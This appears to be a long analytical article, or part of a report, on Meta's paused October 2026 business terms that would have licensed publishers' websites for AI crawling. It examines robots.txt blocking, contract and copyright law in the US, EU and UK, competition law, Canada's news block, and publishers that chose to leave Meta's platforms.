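A publisher might be able to reduce the exposure. The Courier could disallow meta-externalads across the site and add a line allowing only /subscribe/, the section it advertises. The more specific line would take precedence, so a compliant crawler could read the subscription offer but not the news. This would suit a newspaper that advertises only subscriptions. One that pays to promote its articles would have to let the crawler access those too, and Meta doesn't say how much of a site its ads crawler needs to access.

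Part of the problem may have existed before the October proposals and may remain despite the pause. If Southern is right that the existing advertising terms already let Meta train on advertisers' sites, an advertiser that leaves the ads crawler unblocked today has no contractual limit on that training and is relying on Meta's description of what the crawler is for.

Blocking facebookexternalhit has a more visible drawback, because it degrades how a publisher's links look when people share them. According to Dark Visitors, a service that tracks crawlers, 6 per cent of top websites blocked it in 2025.

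### How many sites block Meta's AI crawler

The available evidence on news sites covers individual publishers and doesn't include the percentage that block Meta. In the summer of 2025, Digiday's *Media Briefing* checked the robots.txt files of several large publishers and found that The Guardian, The Washington Post, the Financial Times, The New York Times and News UK all blocked Meta's main AI crawler. These publishers are among the best-resourced in the world, so their choices are little evidence of what a local weekly does.

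According to Digiday, publishers feared that blocking Google's AI crawler would hurt their search rankings, but saw "no such catch" with Meta's, so blocking it was an easy decision. Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that represents online publishers, said they had "no incentive to let Meta scrape their content". If the October terms let Meta reuse what its ads crawler collected, publishers could no longer be sure that blocking the AI crawler was enough.

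Figures for websites in general show that blocking of Meta's crawler has grown. PPC Land reports that about 2 per cent of the world's most popular sites blocked the crawler, meta-externalagent, in August 2024, when about 25 per cent blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's equivalent. Mean CEO put the share blocking Meta's crawler at 19 per cent in October 2026. The 2 and 19 per cent figures may be based on different lists of sites, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

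In March 2026, Meta's crawler, meta-externalagent, accounted for 3.82 per cent of the disallow rules aimed at AI crawlers in a sample of 4,047 robots.txt files from sites on the network of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. The share of sites blocking it could be higher, because one site can block many crawlers. If every site blocked the same 20 crawlers, each crawler would account for only 5 per cent of the rules. The figure is more useful for comparing crawlers. OpenAI's GPTBot accounted for 5.52 per cent, so the sample had about seven rules against Meta's crawler for every ten against OpenAI's. No file in the sample had a rule allowing meta-externalagent.

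A site that blocks meta-externalagent may still be letting in another Meta crawler. PPC Land cites an analysis of crawl logs in which meta-webindexer rose from about 2.2 per cent of tracked AI crawler requests in mid-July 2026 to 37.8 per cent on 9 August. A publisher that wrote its robots.txt file in 2024 would not have named that crawler. Many blocking guides still list FacebookBot, which no longer appears in Meta's documentation. Dark Visitors found that in 2025 only 2 per cent of top websites blocked meta-externalfetcher, the crawler that acts for users.

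### Does Meta obey the files?

The best-known allegation against Meta comes from Drop Site News, an investigative outlet that obtained what it described as internal Meta documents in August 2025. According to PPC Land, the documents describe collection from roughly 6 million websites, including about 100,000 of the most visited domains. PPC Land also reports allegations that a Meta tool bypassed sites' protections. We Distribute's *Is Meta Scraping the Fediverse for AI?* adds the claim that the operation disregarded robots.txt. Stone denied the allegations, calling the list bogus and the story incorrect. They are specific enough to explain publishers' distrust, but they remain disputed.

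Broader measurements don't show whether robots.txt could have kept Meta out. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms for access, found that 15 per cent of AI page fetchers in Europe reached addresses that sites had disallowed. The figure isn't specific to Meta and doesn't cover training crawlers. TollBit also counted every visit to a disallowed page as a bypass, even where the operator had openly reserved the right to make such visits. Visits by meta-externalfetcher could therefore count as bypasses even when it does exactly what Meta says it does.

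A publisher can check its server logs for visits from meta-externalagent to disallowed pages. But another crawler can use that name, so the publisher must also check that the visitor's IP address belongs to Meta. The logs are even less help against a crawler that hides its identity, which is why the News/Media Alliance wanted Meta to scrape only with identified bots.

### Agents that act for a user

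*Meta's scraping fight shows nobody has set the rules for AI agents* (Pachal, 2026) argues that the dispute over Meta's terms is a symptom of the industry's lack of agreed rules for what AI agents may do. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person, such as finding a product or filling in a form, and may visit many websites to do so. Pachal doubts that Meta tried to settle the biggest legal question about AI and the media through a quiet change to its terms. Pachal thinks Meta more likely made the change because tools that build advertisements need to read a business's website, and because agents such as Meta's Muse will visit more sites as people use them more.

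Pachal compares this with reports that banks were seeing "unauthorized" AI agents in customers' accounts. In most cases, customers were using AI services to access their own accounts without the banks' agreement. Customers have a right to access their accounts, but it is unclear whether that right extends to software acting for them.

Meta can defend its exception for meta-externalfetcher by arguing that a browser does not consult robots.txt when a person opens an article, so a program fetching the same article at that person's request should not have to either. A publisher can answer that the reader gets a summary inside Meta AI without seeing the newspaper's advertisements or subscription offer. Meta also weakens its case by saying that the fetcher helps it evaluate and improve its AI agents, which goes beyond the user's request.

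Some rules are in preparation. An IETF working group is drafting a vocabulary that would let sites state separate preferences for AI training and search, but its August 2026 draft notes that several sections lack consensus. In June, both houses of New York's legislature passed a bill that would require crawlers visiting the state's news sites to identify themselves and disclose every use of the content, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

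Pachal's argument explains Meta's likely motive better than it explains the publishers' complaint. Agreed rules for agents would clarify when meta-externalfetcher may ignore a robots.txt file, but would not by themselves stop a company from using a contract to get broader permission. Pachal accepts that publishers had reason to object to the wording, particularly the test credentials, and that they could refuse it only by giving up Meta's business tools.

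## Whether staying on the platform counts as consent

Under section 7 of the proposed terms, a business would have accepted them simply by continuing to use Meta's products. In its October letter, the News/Media Alliance quoted what a business that objected had to do: "stop all access or use of our Products for business or commercial purposes". If a publisher had stayed and later sued Meta for copying its articles, Meta's lawyers could have answered in four steps:

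1. Meta notified the publisher of the new terms.
2. The publisher accepted them by continuing to use its account.
3. By accepting, the publisher gave Meta a licence, meaning permission to copy, for the content of its website.
4. A copyright owner cannot sue over copying that it has licensed.

Meta has not argued that staying on the platform counts as consent. Its spokesperson told Nieman Lab that it had no plans to use the terms as a legal basis for ignoring robots.txt, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Meta May Use Sweeping New Commercial TOS to Avoid Millions* (2026). And because Meta paused the terms before they took effect, no business accepted them by staying. But in October publishers had to decide whether to stay without knowing whether the argument would work, and the lawyer Matt Topic advised assuming that a court would enforce the terms. Campaigners also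 urged publishers to review their Meta accounts before the deadline (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers face Oct. 30 deadline over Meta’s updated crawling terms*).

### Did businesses have notice?

Meta put a notice of the terms in its business dashboard on 2 October, four weeks before they were due to take effect, and posted the full text for preview. A national newspaper that had covered the dispute could not plausibly claim it was unaware of them.

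A bakery that only answers customers on WhatsApp might never have opened the dashboard. American courts have some sympathy for people in that position. In *Douglas v. US District Court* (2007), the federal appeals court that covers California held that a telephone company could not bind a customer to new terms just by posting them on its website. The court reasoned that customers have no duty to keep checking a contract for changes.

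English courts also ask how prominently a company presented an unusual or onerous term. In the leading case, *Interfoto v Stiletto* (1989), a picture library billed an advertising agency £3,783 for returning 47 photographic transparencies late, under a clause on the delivery note. The Court of Appeal refused to enforce the clause because the library had not done enough to draw attention to it. Meta's crawling paragraph looks like this kind of term, since a business that opens a Page to post its opening hours would not expect to license its whole website. Stephen Beale, the editor who first published the paragraph, found it only by comparing the old and new texts. By late October, though, the press had publicised the paragraph more than Meta had, and a publisher that knew about it would get little help from *Interfoto*.

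### Acceptance by continued use

American courts often find that someone who knows the terms and takes the benefit anyway has accepted them. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio, a web services company, used automated software to query a database of domain-name owners every day for sales leads. Each reply came with terms restricting the use of the data for marketing. Verio pointed out that it saw the terms only after receiving the data and had never clicked to agree. The federal appeals court in New York held that Verio was bound because it kept querying the database after it knew the terms. In that case the terms bound the scraper, but the same reasoning would help Meta against a publisher that kept posting to its Page in December.

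California, where Meta is based, limits this somewhat. In *Badie v. Bank of America* (1998), a bank had reserved the power to change its customers' terms and used it to add an arbitration clause. A state appeals court refused to allow this, because customers who had agreed to changes would not have expected them to cover a subject missing from the original contract. A newspaper with a Page and no advertising account could make the same argument about crawling. An advertiser would have a weaker case, since the existing advertising terms already provide for some crawling. California courts can also strike down terms that are both very one-sided and imposed without real choice, but they do so less readily for a business than for a consumer.

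Under English law, one side generally cannot change a contract alone. The other side has to agree, and while silence by itself is not agreement, conduct can be. An English court would probably treat a publisher that knew about the new terms and kept buying advertisements as having agreed to them. The publisher also gets something in return, because Meta keeps providing a service it could otherwise withdraw.

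The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 might not help British publishers much. Between businesses, it mainly controls clauses that limit a company's own liability or obligations, whereas Meta's clause took rights from the customer. The Act also exempts contracts to the extent that they create or transfer interests in copyright.

The News/Media Alliance wrote that publishers would be giving up their journalism "under duress". Duress can cancel an agreement, but the English test is hard to meet. Pakistan International Airlines, then the only airline flying direct between the UK and Pakistan, told a travel agent that it would get a new contract only if it gave up its claims for unpaid commission. The agent depended on the airline's tickets and signed. In *Times Travel* (2021), the Supreme Court upheld the agreement because the threat was lawful and the airline genuinely believed it was entitled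 to what it demanded. A newspaper that signed because it depended on Facebook would face the same difficulty. It would do better to rely on competition law, which deals directly with market power.

### Refusing in advance

Before the terms took effect, the News/Media Alliance tried to stop Meta from treating its members' continued use of the platforms as consent. In a letter, it gave notice that if Meta adopted the terms over its members' objections, "our members do not consent to them". It added that members' presence on Meta's platforms could not give Meta any right to their websites, and that Meta needed express written permission.

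The demand for written permission goes beyond what the law requires. Meta's terms would have granted a non-exclusive licence, which leaves the owner free to license others. In both the United States and the UK, such a licence can be oral or implied from conduct, and only an exclusive licence has to be in writing.

A publisher also probably cannot reject terms in a letter and then accept the service they govern. Courts judge agreement by how a party's words and actions would look to a reasonable observer. Here the publisher would have refused in writing while doing exactly what Meta had defined as acceptance. After *Verio*, an American court might well give more weight to the actions.

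English employment law offers publishers a better precedent. In *Rigby v Ferodo* (1988), an employer cut an employee's wages without his agreement, and he kept working while making clear that he objected. The House of Lords held that he had not accepted the cut and was owed the difference. But his contract entitled him to the old wage until the employer properly ended the contract, and a publisher probably has no comparable right to keep its Facebook Page on the old terms.

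Once Meta had the letter, it knew that the Alliance's members objected, and it could have closed their accounts. If it had kept serving them and taking their advertising money, a publisher could still argue that Meta had chosen to continue without their consent. The letter might also have increased damages, since an American court can award more for copying that it finds wilful. An individual publisher would have been safer sending its own notice, because Meta could dispute the Alliance's authority to reject a contract for each of its more than 2,000 members.

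### Content the business does not own

Even a publisher that had clearly accepted the terms could license only what it owned, but the drafts' wording covered much more. Two examples show where the argument fails.

Suppose a Harwick resident posts a Facebook link to an investigation by a small magazine that has no Meta Business account. The draft covered web addresses "made available through" users' use of Meta's products, so its wording authorised Meta to collect the investigation. But the magazine received no notice and used no Meta service, so it did not accept the terms. The resident does not own the article and cannot license it. The Harwick Courier, the invented newspaper from the earlier sections, cannot license it either, even if the resident posted the link on the Courier's Page.

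Meta lost a case about how far its terms reach when it sued Bright Data, a data-collection company, for scraping public Facebook and Instagram pages. In January 2024 Judge Edward Chen ruled for Bright Data, holding that Meta's terms bind only logged-in users, according to Walker's *Bright Data v Meta 2026*. Meta then dropped its remaining claim and gave up its right to appeal. Farella Braun + Martel's *Major Decision Affects Law of Scraping and Online Data Collection* notes that, for years before the ruling, Meta had cited its terms in letters and lawsuits meant to deter scrapers. The ruling depended on the wording of the terms then in force, but if they did not bind a company that visited Facebook without logging in, it is hard to see how new ones could bind a magazine that never visited.

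Meta could still fetch the magazine's public pages, but without a licence it would have to defend the copying under copyright law.

The second example is a news agency photograph that the Courier uses to illustrate its report on the library closure. Its contract with the agency lets it publish the picture on its own pages but, as is usual, does not let it pass that right on to anyone else. If the Courier accepted Meta's terms, it would be authorising Meta to copy a picture that the Courier had no right to license. The agency would keep all its rights and could sue Meta. In American law, Meta's honest belief that it had permission would not prevent a finding of infringement but could reduce the damages.

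The same is true of syndicated columns, readers' comments and work by freelancers who kept their copyright. A single news page can mix several of these with the newspaper's own reporting, and a crawler can't reliably tell them apart. So a licence from the Courier would protect Meta against a lawsuit by the Courier over staff reporting, but leave it exposed to lawsuits from almost everyone else whose work appears on the site.

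### The indemnity

Meta's draft passed the cost of that exposure to the business. According to the News/Media Alliance, section 6a required publishers to indemnify Meta (cover its losses) if a third party brought a claim over the use of the content in Meta's products. The Alliance also said publishers had to make "an impossible warranty", apparently a promise that they held the rights to everything Meta might collect.

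In the Courier's case, the picture agency would sue Meta. Meta would defend or settle the claim, then bill the Courier for its legal fees and anything it had to pay the agency. American law allows a court to award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work that the owner registered in time. If Meta had copied 200 agency pictures from the Courier's archive and a court awarded the minimum for each, the Courier could owe $150,000 before legal fees, even though Meta had decided to copy them. The agency might also sue the Courier for breaking their contract.

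Indemnities of this kind are common in platform contracts, and they make sense for posts. A platform cannot check who owns every photograph its users upload, and the person uploading it is better placed to know. But with crawling, Meta would choose which pages to copy and what to do with them, and the publisher might never find out. The publisher could not reduce its risk by being careful about what it posted.

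A court might not have enforced the whole indemnity. California law voids a promise to indemnify someone for a future act if that person knows the act is unlawful when doing it. That exception would be of little use to a local paper, which would have to prove what Meta knew, probably in expensive litigation.

### What a licence would add in the United States

A licence would matter less to Meta if the law clearly allowed it to train on news articles without one. In the United States, that depends on whether the training is fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's value or market. A use is more likely to qualify if it is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose rather than replacing the original.

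In June 2025, Meta won a lawsuit brought by thirteen authors over its use of their books to train its Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria in California ruled that the training was fair use on the evidence before the court, largely because the authors had not shown that Llama had harmed the market for their books. He wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, and he expected authors with better evidence of harm to win.

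Two days earlier, another California judge, William Alsup, had ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that the AI company's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the settlement was approved in July 2026 and calls it a benchmark for developers training on unlicensed material. It is a poor benchmark for Meta's crawling, because it settled claims over pirated books and creates no precedent.

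In the first appellate ruling, on 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that the AI company Ross Intelligence had not made fair use of Westlaw's headnotes when it trained a search tool for lawyers on them. Headnotes are short summaries of legal points that editors write for Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports that Ross defended its use by arguing that it had only trained a system on the headnotes and had not republished them. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves replied that the training was an intermediate step towards a product that did the same job as Westlaw, and called the use "minimally transformative at best".

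Rights holders and their critics disagree about the ruling's wider importance. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, Madigan (2026) argued in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the ruling should worry generative AI companies facing lawsuits. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the decision a disservice to fair use. Before the ruling, Jahner's *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (2026) noted that the case differs from those against Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI because Ross's tool did not generate text, Thomson Reuters's headnotes were less creative than most writing, and the two companies' products competed more directly.

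The decision may not be final. In October Ross asked for more time to seek a rehearing, calling the case "the first appellate case to address" whether AI training is fair use, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026). It has since urged the full court to reconsider, arguing that the panel "asked the wrong question" at every turn, as Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reported. Third Circuit decisions also do not bind courts in California, where claimants would be most likely to sue Meta.

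For a news publisher, the outcome would probably depend on the product. If Meta AI used the Courier's report to tell a resident why the library was closing, the Courier could argue, as Thomson Reuters did, that Meta had copied its work to build a substitute. That argument would be much harder to make if Meta used the report to improve a tool that writes advertisements for shoe shops. If Meta had a valid licence covering the use, it would not need to win the argument in either case. American courts also generally expect the copyright owner to prove that a disputed use fell outside the licence, so the Courier would have had to show that a product was outside the undefined category of "advertising and business products".

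Permission could also weaken claims that don't depend on fair use. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers suing Anthropic in October 2026 alleged that the company had circumvented technological protections. A publisher that had authorised Meta to open test accounts would struggle to make a similar complaint about its registration wall.

### The European Union and the UK

An exception in Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work, including a company, copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material to find patterns. Copyright owners can opt out by expressly reserving their rights, and for material on the web they should do so in machine-readable form. AI companies rely on the exception to justify training, and the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these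 reservations.

Meta's terms could have made an opt-out much less useful. An opt-out stops a company from relying on the exception, but a company with a licence does not need it. If a French newspaper had reserved its rights in its robots.txt file and later accepted Meta's terms, a court would have had to decide whether the file or the contract prevailed, as in the Courier's case.

UK law is stricter. Its exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research, and the UK has no general fair use defence like the American one. In December 2024 the government consulted on a wider exception with an opt-out, like the EU's, but a company that copies articles in the UK for commercial training still generally needs permission. A licence would therefore be worth more to Meta there than in the United States, at least for copying done in the UK. But many companies train their models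 elsewhere. Getty Images, a picture agency, had to drop its main training claim against Stability AI, which makes an image generator, because it could not show that the training took place in the UK.

### The market for paid licences

Meta already pays some publishers for what the terms would have let it take for free. Digiday's *Meta enters AI licensing fray* reports that Meta signed seven multi-year deals with publishers, including CNN, Fox News, People Inc. and USA Today Co., to use their content in Llama. The USA Today deal covers new and archived material from a network of 200 local publications. Meta had an earlier agreement with Reuters to answer users' questions about current events. The prices are secret, and it isn't known whether Meta pays a lump sum or pays by use.

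Free permission would weaken the next publisher's position in such a negotiation. If the Courier's public articles were already licensed through its Facebook Page, Meta would have reason to pay only for what it could not get that way, such as the subscriber archive, a clean feed of new stories or the right to show whole articles to users. USA Today Co. has plenty of these to sell, but a local paper whose articles are all free to read has very few. The second draft would have weakened publishers' position less than the first, because a licence limited to advertising and business products would not clearly replace a deal for a general model.

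The News/Media Alliance warned that the terms risked "undermining the robust licensing market" for publishers' content, but it did not quantify that loss. The letter cites an estimate that Meta owes American publishers $1.9 billion a year, but that figure does not account for AI, so it does not measure what the crawling permission was worth. The Alliance asked for a way to opt in to scraping separately from getting a business account. Norwegian publishers wanted a separate, voluntary and paid agreement for any use of journalism in AI products, according to the Associated Press report that Buchanan republished.

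Paid deals also matter in court, because under the fourth fair use factor a publisher can try to show that unlicensed training costs it licence fees. The trial court in the Ross case accepted that a market for AI training licences counts, which Klehr's *In a first of its kind ruling* describes as very useful to the plaintiffs in other AI cases. Mills reads the Third Circuit's decision as going further and ruling out fair use wherever such a market exists or is emerging. In 2025, the two California judges rejected counting lost licence fees as harm. They thought it circular, because an owner is entitled to a fee only if the use is not fair. If the Third Circuit's approach spreads, each paid deal will help publishers prove that a market exists, while thousands of free licences would help Meta argue that the market rate is zero.

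### Does asking for permission concede that it is needed?

Maria Pallante heads the Association of American Publishers (AAP), which represents book, journal and education publishers. In AAP's *Publishers Demand That Meta Drop Onerous New Terms of Service* (2026), Pallante argued that Meta, by proposing the terms, was "implicitly acknowledging that permission is required" to use creative works to develop its products. If she is right, the terms would weaken Meta's fair use defence in every pending case.

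This is a weak legal argument, because a company may want a licence simply to avoid being sued. The US Supreme Court made that point in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994). The rap group 2 Live Crew had asked to parody the song "Oh, Pretty Woman", was refused, and released its version anyway. The court said the request did not show that the group thought its parody was unlawful, since it might have asked in good faith to avoid litigation. Pallante's reasoning would also make Meta's earlier paid deals a confession, but Luke Stillman of the advisory firm Madison and Wall told Digiday that those deals "preempt potential copyright litigation".

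Ross also asked for a licence in its case. Thomson Reuters refused, and Ross then got the material through another company, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*. Thomson Reuters urged the appeals court to treat this as bad faith. But in the passages TechSpot quotes, the court relied on how Ross used the headnotes and whom its product competed with.

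Some of what Meta sought permission for has little to do with fair use. Opening test accounts on a publisher's site raises questions about access and the site's terms, and a company could want consent for that while believing that training on public articles is lawful. Pallante's stronger argument is that the licence would "unreasonably expropriate" works "completely unconnected with their commercial use of Meta". A book publisher that runs a Page to announce author events has given Meta no obvious reason to expect rights in its books.

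## Why publishers say they could not refuse

Theo Bamber of the News Media Association accused Meta of "holding news publishers over a barrel". His accusation depends on two premises, that publishers need the audience they reach through Meta and that under the proposed terms they could refuse only by leaving. If both are true, a publisher's acceptance would be poor evidence that it thought the trade was fair.

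Other trade bodies made the same complaint. According to the Associated Press report that Buchanan republished, Maria Pallante of the Association of American Publishers accused Meta of "compelling such consent" from its commercial users. *Norske mediehus vant frem mot Meta i retten* (Aarli-Grøndalen, 2026) reports that the Norwegian Media Businesses' Association (MBL) described the choice as accepting the terms or deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts.

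Publishers are largely right that they could not refuse the terms without leaving Meta's platforms. A publisher that stopped advertising but kept its Page would still have been covered, because managing a Page was enough to make it a business user. It could have blocked Meta's crawlers, but it would still have accepted the terms.

Meta could still answer that publishers have a choice, even if it is a hard one. A Page is free, Meta has no general duty to provide one, and a company that raises its prices does not coerce its customers. Publishers would reply that they spent years building a following on Facebook under terms that asked for no such licence, and that they cannot move those followers to another service. The strength of that reply depends on how much they would lose by leaving.

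### Dependence, dominance, tying and exploitation

Critics of the terms have used four ideas from competition law, sometimes interchangeably. Two describe a company's position and two describe what it does.

Dependence has to be assessed separately for each customer. The Harwick Courier, the invented weekly from the earlier sections, depends on Meta if it finds a third of its readers through Facebook and could not replace them within a year, but a rival does not if nearly all its readers subscribe by email.

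A firm is dominant when it has enough power across a whole market to act largely independently of its competitors and customers. The Courier may also depend on its printer, if no other plant nearby could take the job at short notice, but that wouldn't make the printer dominant. According to MBL, the Norwegian court agreed that Meta is dominant. UK law has its own test for dominance, and both UK and EU law allow a firm to be dominant as long as it does not abuse its position.

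Tying means supplying one product only to customers who also take a second. In 2004 the European Commission found that Microsoft had broken competition law by supplying Windows only with its own media player built in. The main concern was harm to makers of rival players, since every new Windows computer already had Microsoft's.

A dominant firm exploits its customers when it harms them directly, by charging an excessive price or imposing unfair terms that they cannot realistically refuse. It can do this without shutting out any competitor.

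The law professor Benjamin Sobel's comparison of Meta's terms with tying describes the pressure on publishers well. But a tying case would be harder to bring, because the publisher would have been giving something up rather than buying a second product. The Courier could still have sold the same articles to OpenAI after licensing them to Meta, so other AI developers would not have lost their supply, though they might resent paying for what Meta got free.

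Meta could also argue that there was only one product. Advertisements for a shop's stock need to show the right prices, so reading the shop's website is arguably part of the advertising service. The argument is much less convincing for a newspaper that uses Facebook to post links to its articles.

American law has a closer parallel in reciprocal dealing, where a company uses its power in one trade to win another from the same partner. In *FTC v. Consolidated Foods* (1965), a large food company bought a maker of dehydrated onion and garlic, then pressed its suppliers to buy from that business. The Supreme Court treated this as a threat to competition. Meta's terms would similarly have had publishers supply content to keep a service. But the 1965 case was also about harm to rival sellers, while publishers complain mainly of harm to themselves, so exploitation describes their case better.

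### How much of the news audience comes from Meta

Facebook still reaches a large news audience. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 38 per cent of American adults said they regularly got news there, and 20 per cent said the same of Instagram. The Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of 48 countries and territories found that 36 per cent of people used Facebook for news each week.

These figures measure how many people see news on the platforms, whether or not they visit a publisher's website. A Facebook user who reads the Courier's headline about the library and scrolls past is counted, but the Courier earns nothing from it.

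Chartbeat, which measures traffic for publishers, found that Facebook sent news sites 67 per cent fewer visits in late 2024 than two years earlier. A year later, it reported a 43 per cent fall over three years. Both periods began around the end of 2022, so some of the traffic seems to have returned during 2025, though the sample of sites may have changed. Digiday also reported a slight recovery.

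The best-known figure for Facebook's share of publishers' traffic comes from Jeffrey Eisenach, an economist at the consultancy NERA, who put it at 13 per cent in 2019 and thought it had probably fallen since, according to State of Digital Publishing. Eisenach also estimated that visits from content shared on Facebook were worth only 1 to 1.5 per cent of publishers' revenue. On that estimate, a newspaper with revenue of $2 million a year would lose $20,000 to $30,000 if all those visits stopped. That would hurt a small newsroom but would hardly leave it with no choice.

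Meta commissioned the research behind these figures, which describe publishers as a group. A large newspaper with many subscribers and plenty of search traffic can depend on Facebook much less than a local site that readers find mostly through neighbourhood Facebook groups. An average also misses readers who arrive through Facebook, sign up for a newsletter and subscribe months later.

Publishers also depend on Meta's decisions about what users see. Press Gazette's *Facebook cash-for-links scheme excludes publishers (for now)* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that new monthly limits on how many links a Page could post did not apply to news publishers. It was published on 7 October, in the same month as the dispute over the terms. Meta could decide whether to continue the exemption. One of Norwegian publishers' three demands was that Meta should not marginalise publishers on its platforms for refusing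 to sign the new terms.

### The news block in Canada

Canada is a test of what publishers lose when they disappear from Meta's platforms. In June 2023 Parliament passed the Online News Act, which requires large platforms to pay for the news they make available. Google agreed to pay $100 million a year and kept news in its search results. Meta instead began blocking news links and publishers' accounts for users in Canada in August 2023.

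The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill University and the University of Toronto, studied the first year of the block in *Old News, New Reality* (2024). It surveyed Canadians and counted likes, comments, shares and other engagement for Canadian news outlets' accounts on the main social media platforms before and after the block. Engagement on Facebook and Instagram fell by 85 per cent.

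Much of that fall was inevitable, because people could not engage with posts that Meta did not show them. But total engagement across all platforms also fell, by 43 per cent, which suggests that readers did not follow their newspapers to YouTube, TikTok or X in large enough numbers to make up the loss. The group also found that 212 local outlets, about 30 per cent of those previously active on social media, had stopped posting anywhere. Only 22 per cent of Canadians knew about the block.

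These numbers do not measure lost income, because likes are not visits or subscriptions. Axel Bruns, a media researcher at Queensland University of Technology in Australia, describes a collapse in visits to Canadian news sites. He says regional and local outlets were especially affected because Facebook was often a key source of their readers. He adds that publishers and readers found partial workarounds, such as posting the text of an article without its link.

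Local papers have described some of what they lost when Meta blocked them. The Kitchissippi Times in Ottawa had used Facebook to update residents on the clean-up after a severe thunderstorm, Senack wrote in *Meta is threatening the future of Kitchissippi Times*. The Picton Gazette in Ontario kept its accounts longer than most Canadian outlets before Meta blocked them too, according to the paper's *farewell facebook*.

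The Bowen Island Undercurrent in British Columbia partly adapted by building up its newsletter, which Meta does not control. In *Local journalism needs your support*, editor Alex Kurial writes that social media discussion dropped dramatically, but that the newsletter became much more popular and now goes out twice a week. The article is an appeal for donations, though, so the newsletter's growth had evidently not solved the paper's financial problems.

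The block is only a rough guide to what would have happened to a publisher that left because of the October terms. It applied to every news outlet in Canada at once, so researchers had no unaffected Canadian outlets for comparison. Facebook traffic to publishers in other countries also fell during the same period, so some of the decline would probably have happened without the block.

The Canadian experience overstates the harm of leaving in one respect, because Meta also stopped ordinary users in Canada from posting news links. If the Courier had deleted its Page in October, its readers could still have shared its articles with their friends. But a publisher that left Facebook on its own would have been worse off in another way, because it would have left its followers to rivals that stayed, whereas no Canadian newspaper could gain from a competitor's absence.

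The block was still in force in early November 2026, when *Canada and Meta are talking again, but Facebook's news blackout remains* (Murray, 2026) listed preliminary talks, a regulatory case and AI licensing as possible ways to end it. In *News 'very likely' coming back to Meta platforms in Canada* (Shankar, 2026), Rachel Curran, Meta Canada's head of public policy, said news was "very likely" to return. She hoped for a resolution through trade talks between Canada and the United States, with a target of the end of the year.

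In *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act* (2026), Nick Heer doubted that Meta would allow news links again if it had to pay for them. Heer expected Canada to heavily rewrite or repeal the Online News Act, and saw Curran's remarks as a pressure tactic.

Two weeks later, after Politico reported that a deal was close, the culture minister, Marc Miller, refused to discuss the talks (Global News' *Talks with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal, Miller says*). Miller had already said that the Online News Act and a companion law on streaming had not worked as quickly as the government hoped. On 21 November, MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026) reported that Curran was still linking any deal to the trade talks.

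### Two publishers that decided to leave

At least two local publishers announced that they would leave in response to the October terms. Fjell-Ljom, a weekly in the Norwegian town of Røros, said it would permanently delete its Facebook page on 1 January 2027. The Swedish trade magazine Journalisten called it the first paper in the Nordic countries to close its page after the changes (*Norsk tidning lämnar Facebook efter Metas nya villkor*, 2026).

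The terms were only one of Fjell-Ljom's reasons for deleting its Facebook page. The paper's editor, Liv Maren Mæhre Vold, called the rules on Meta's platforms "completely unacceptable" for independent media. She said that journalism from two other Norwegian papers had been removed and their reporters' private accounts blocked, according to *Fjell-Ljom sletter Facebook-siden* (Aarli-Grøndalen, 2026). Fjell-Ljom was also concerned about copyright and the protection of sources. It plans to rely on its website, newsletter and print edition, and has invited readers to debate in its own comment sections.

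Fjell-Ljom's leaving date makes it harder to say that the paper was refusing the terms. When the paper announced that it would leave, Meta still planned to start the terms on 20 November. Meta's rule treats continued use as acceptance, so the paper would have accepted them by staying for another six weeks. Most of its complaints do not concern the terms, so the pause gives it little reason to stay.

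McKinley Park News, which covers a Chicago neighbourhood, is leaving Facebook and Instagram, its editor, Justin Kerr, announced on 21 October (*Our Local News Is Leaving Facebook, Instagram and Meta*). Kerr objected to Meta collecting articles from the publication's own website, which is entirely separate from Meta's platforms. The site also has registered members, and Kerr read the clause on test credentials as letting Meta send "fake AI-driven bots" among them.

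The first delay did not change the decision to leave. Kerr's post about it, *Meta blinks and delays new commercial terms* (2026), used an image whose file name indicated that the site was still leaving. On 17 November, after Meta had taken the terms down, Kerr cancelled the departure under the headline *Meta Blinks on Terms, So We Won't Leave (Yet)*.

Both papers show that leaving was possible, at least for small publishers with their own channels. McKinley Park News also shows that a publisher can value Facebook without being willing to accept any terms to stay on it. Kerr was ready to leave when staying meant granting the licence, and stayed once it no longer did. The site did not object in principle to selling its work to AI companies, since its classified advertisements included one offering "AI Training Data" for sale.

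Two departures are weak evidence about the thousands of publishers that announced nothing. The publishers most willing to leave are probably those that depend least on Meta. Many that stayed may have been waiting, since the deadline moved twice and no publisher ever had to make the final choice.

Some publishers were also trying a third course, organising together against the terms, as Guaglione (2026) described in *Meta delays rollout of updated commercial terms amid publishers' collective pushback*. In *Meta's AI grab meets resistance, presenting an opportunity for news media publishers*, media executive Jon Accarrino (2026) treated the dispute as a chance for publishers to ask what they should get in return for their content.

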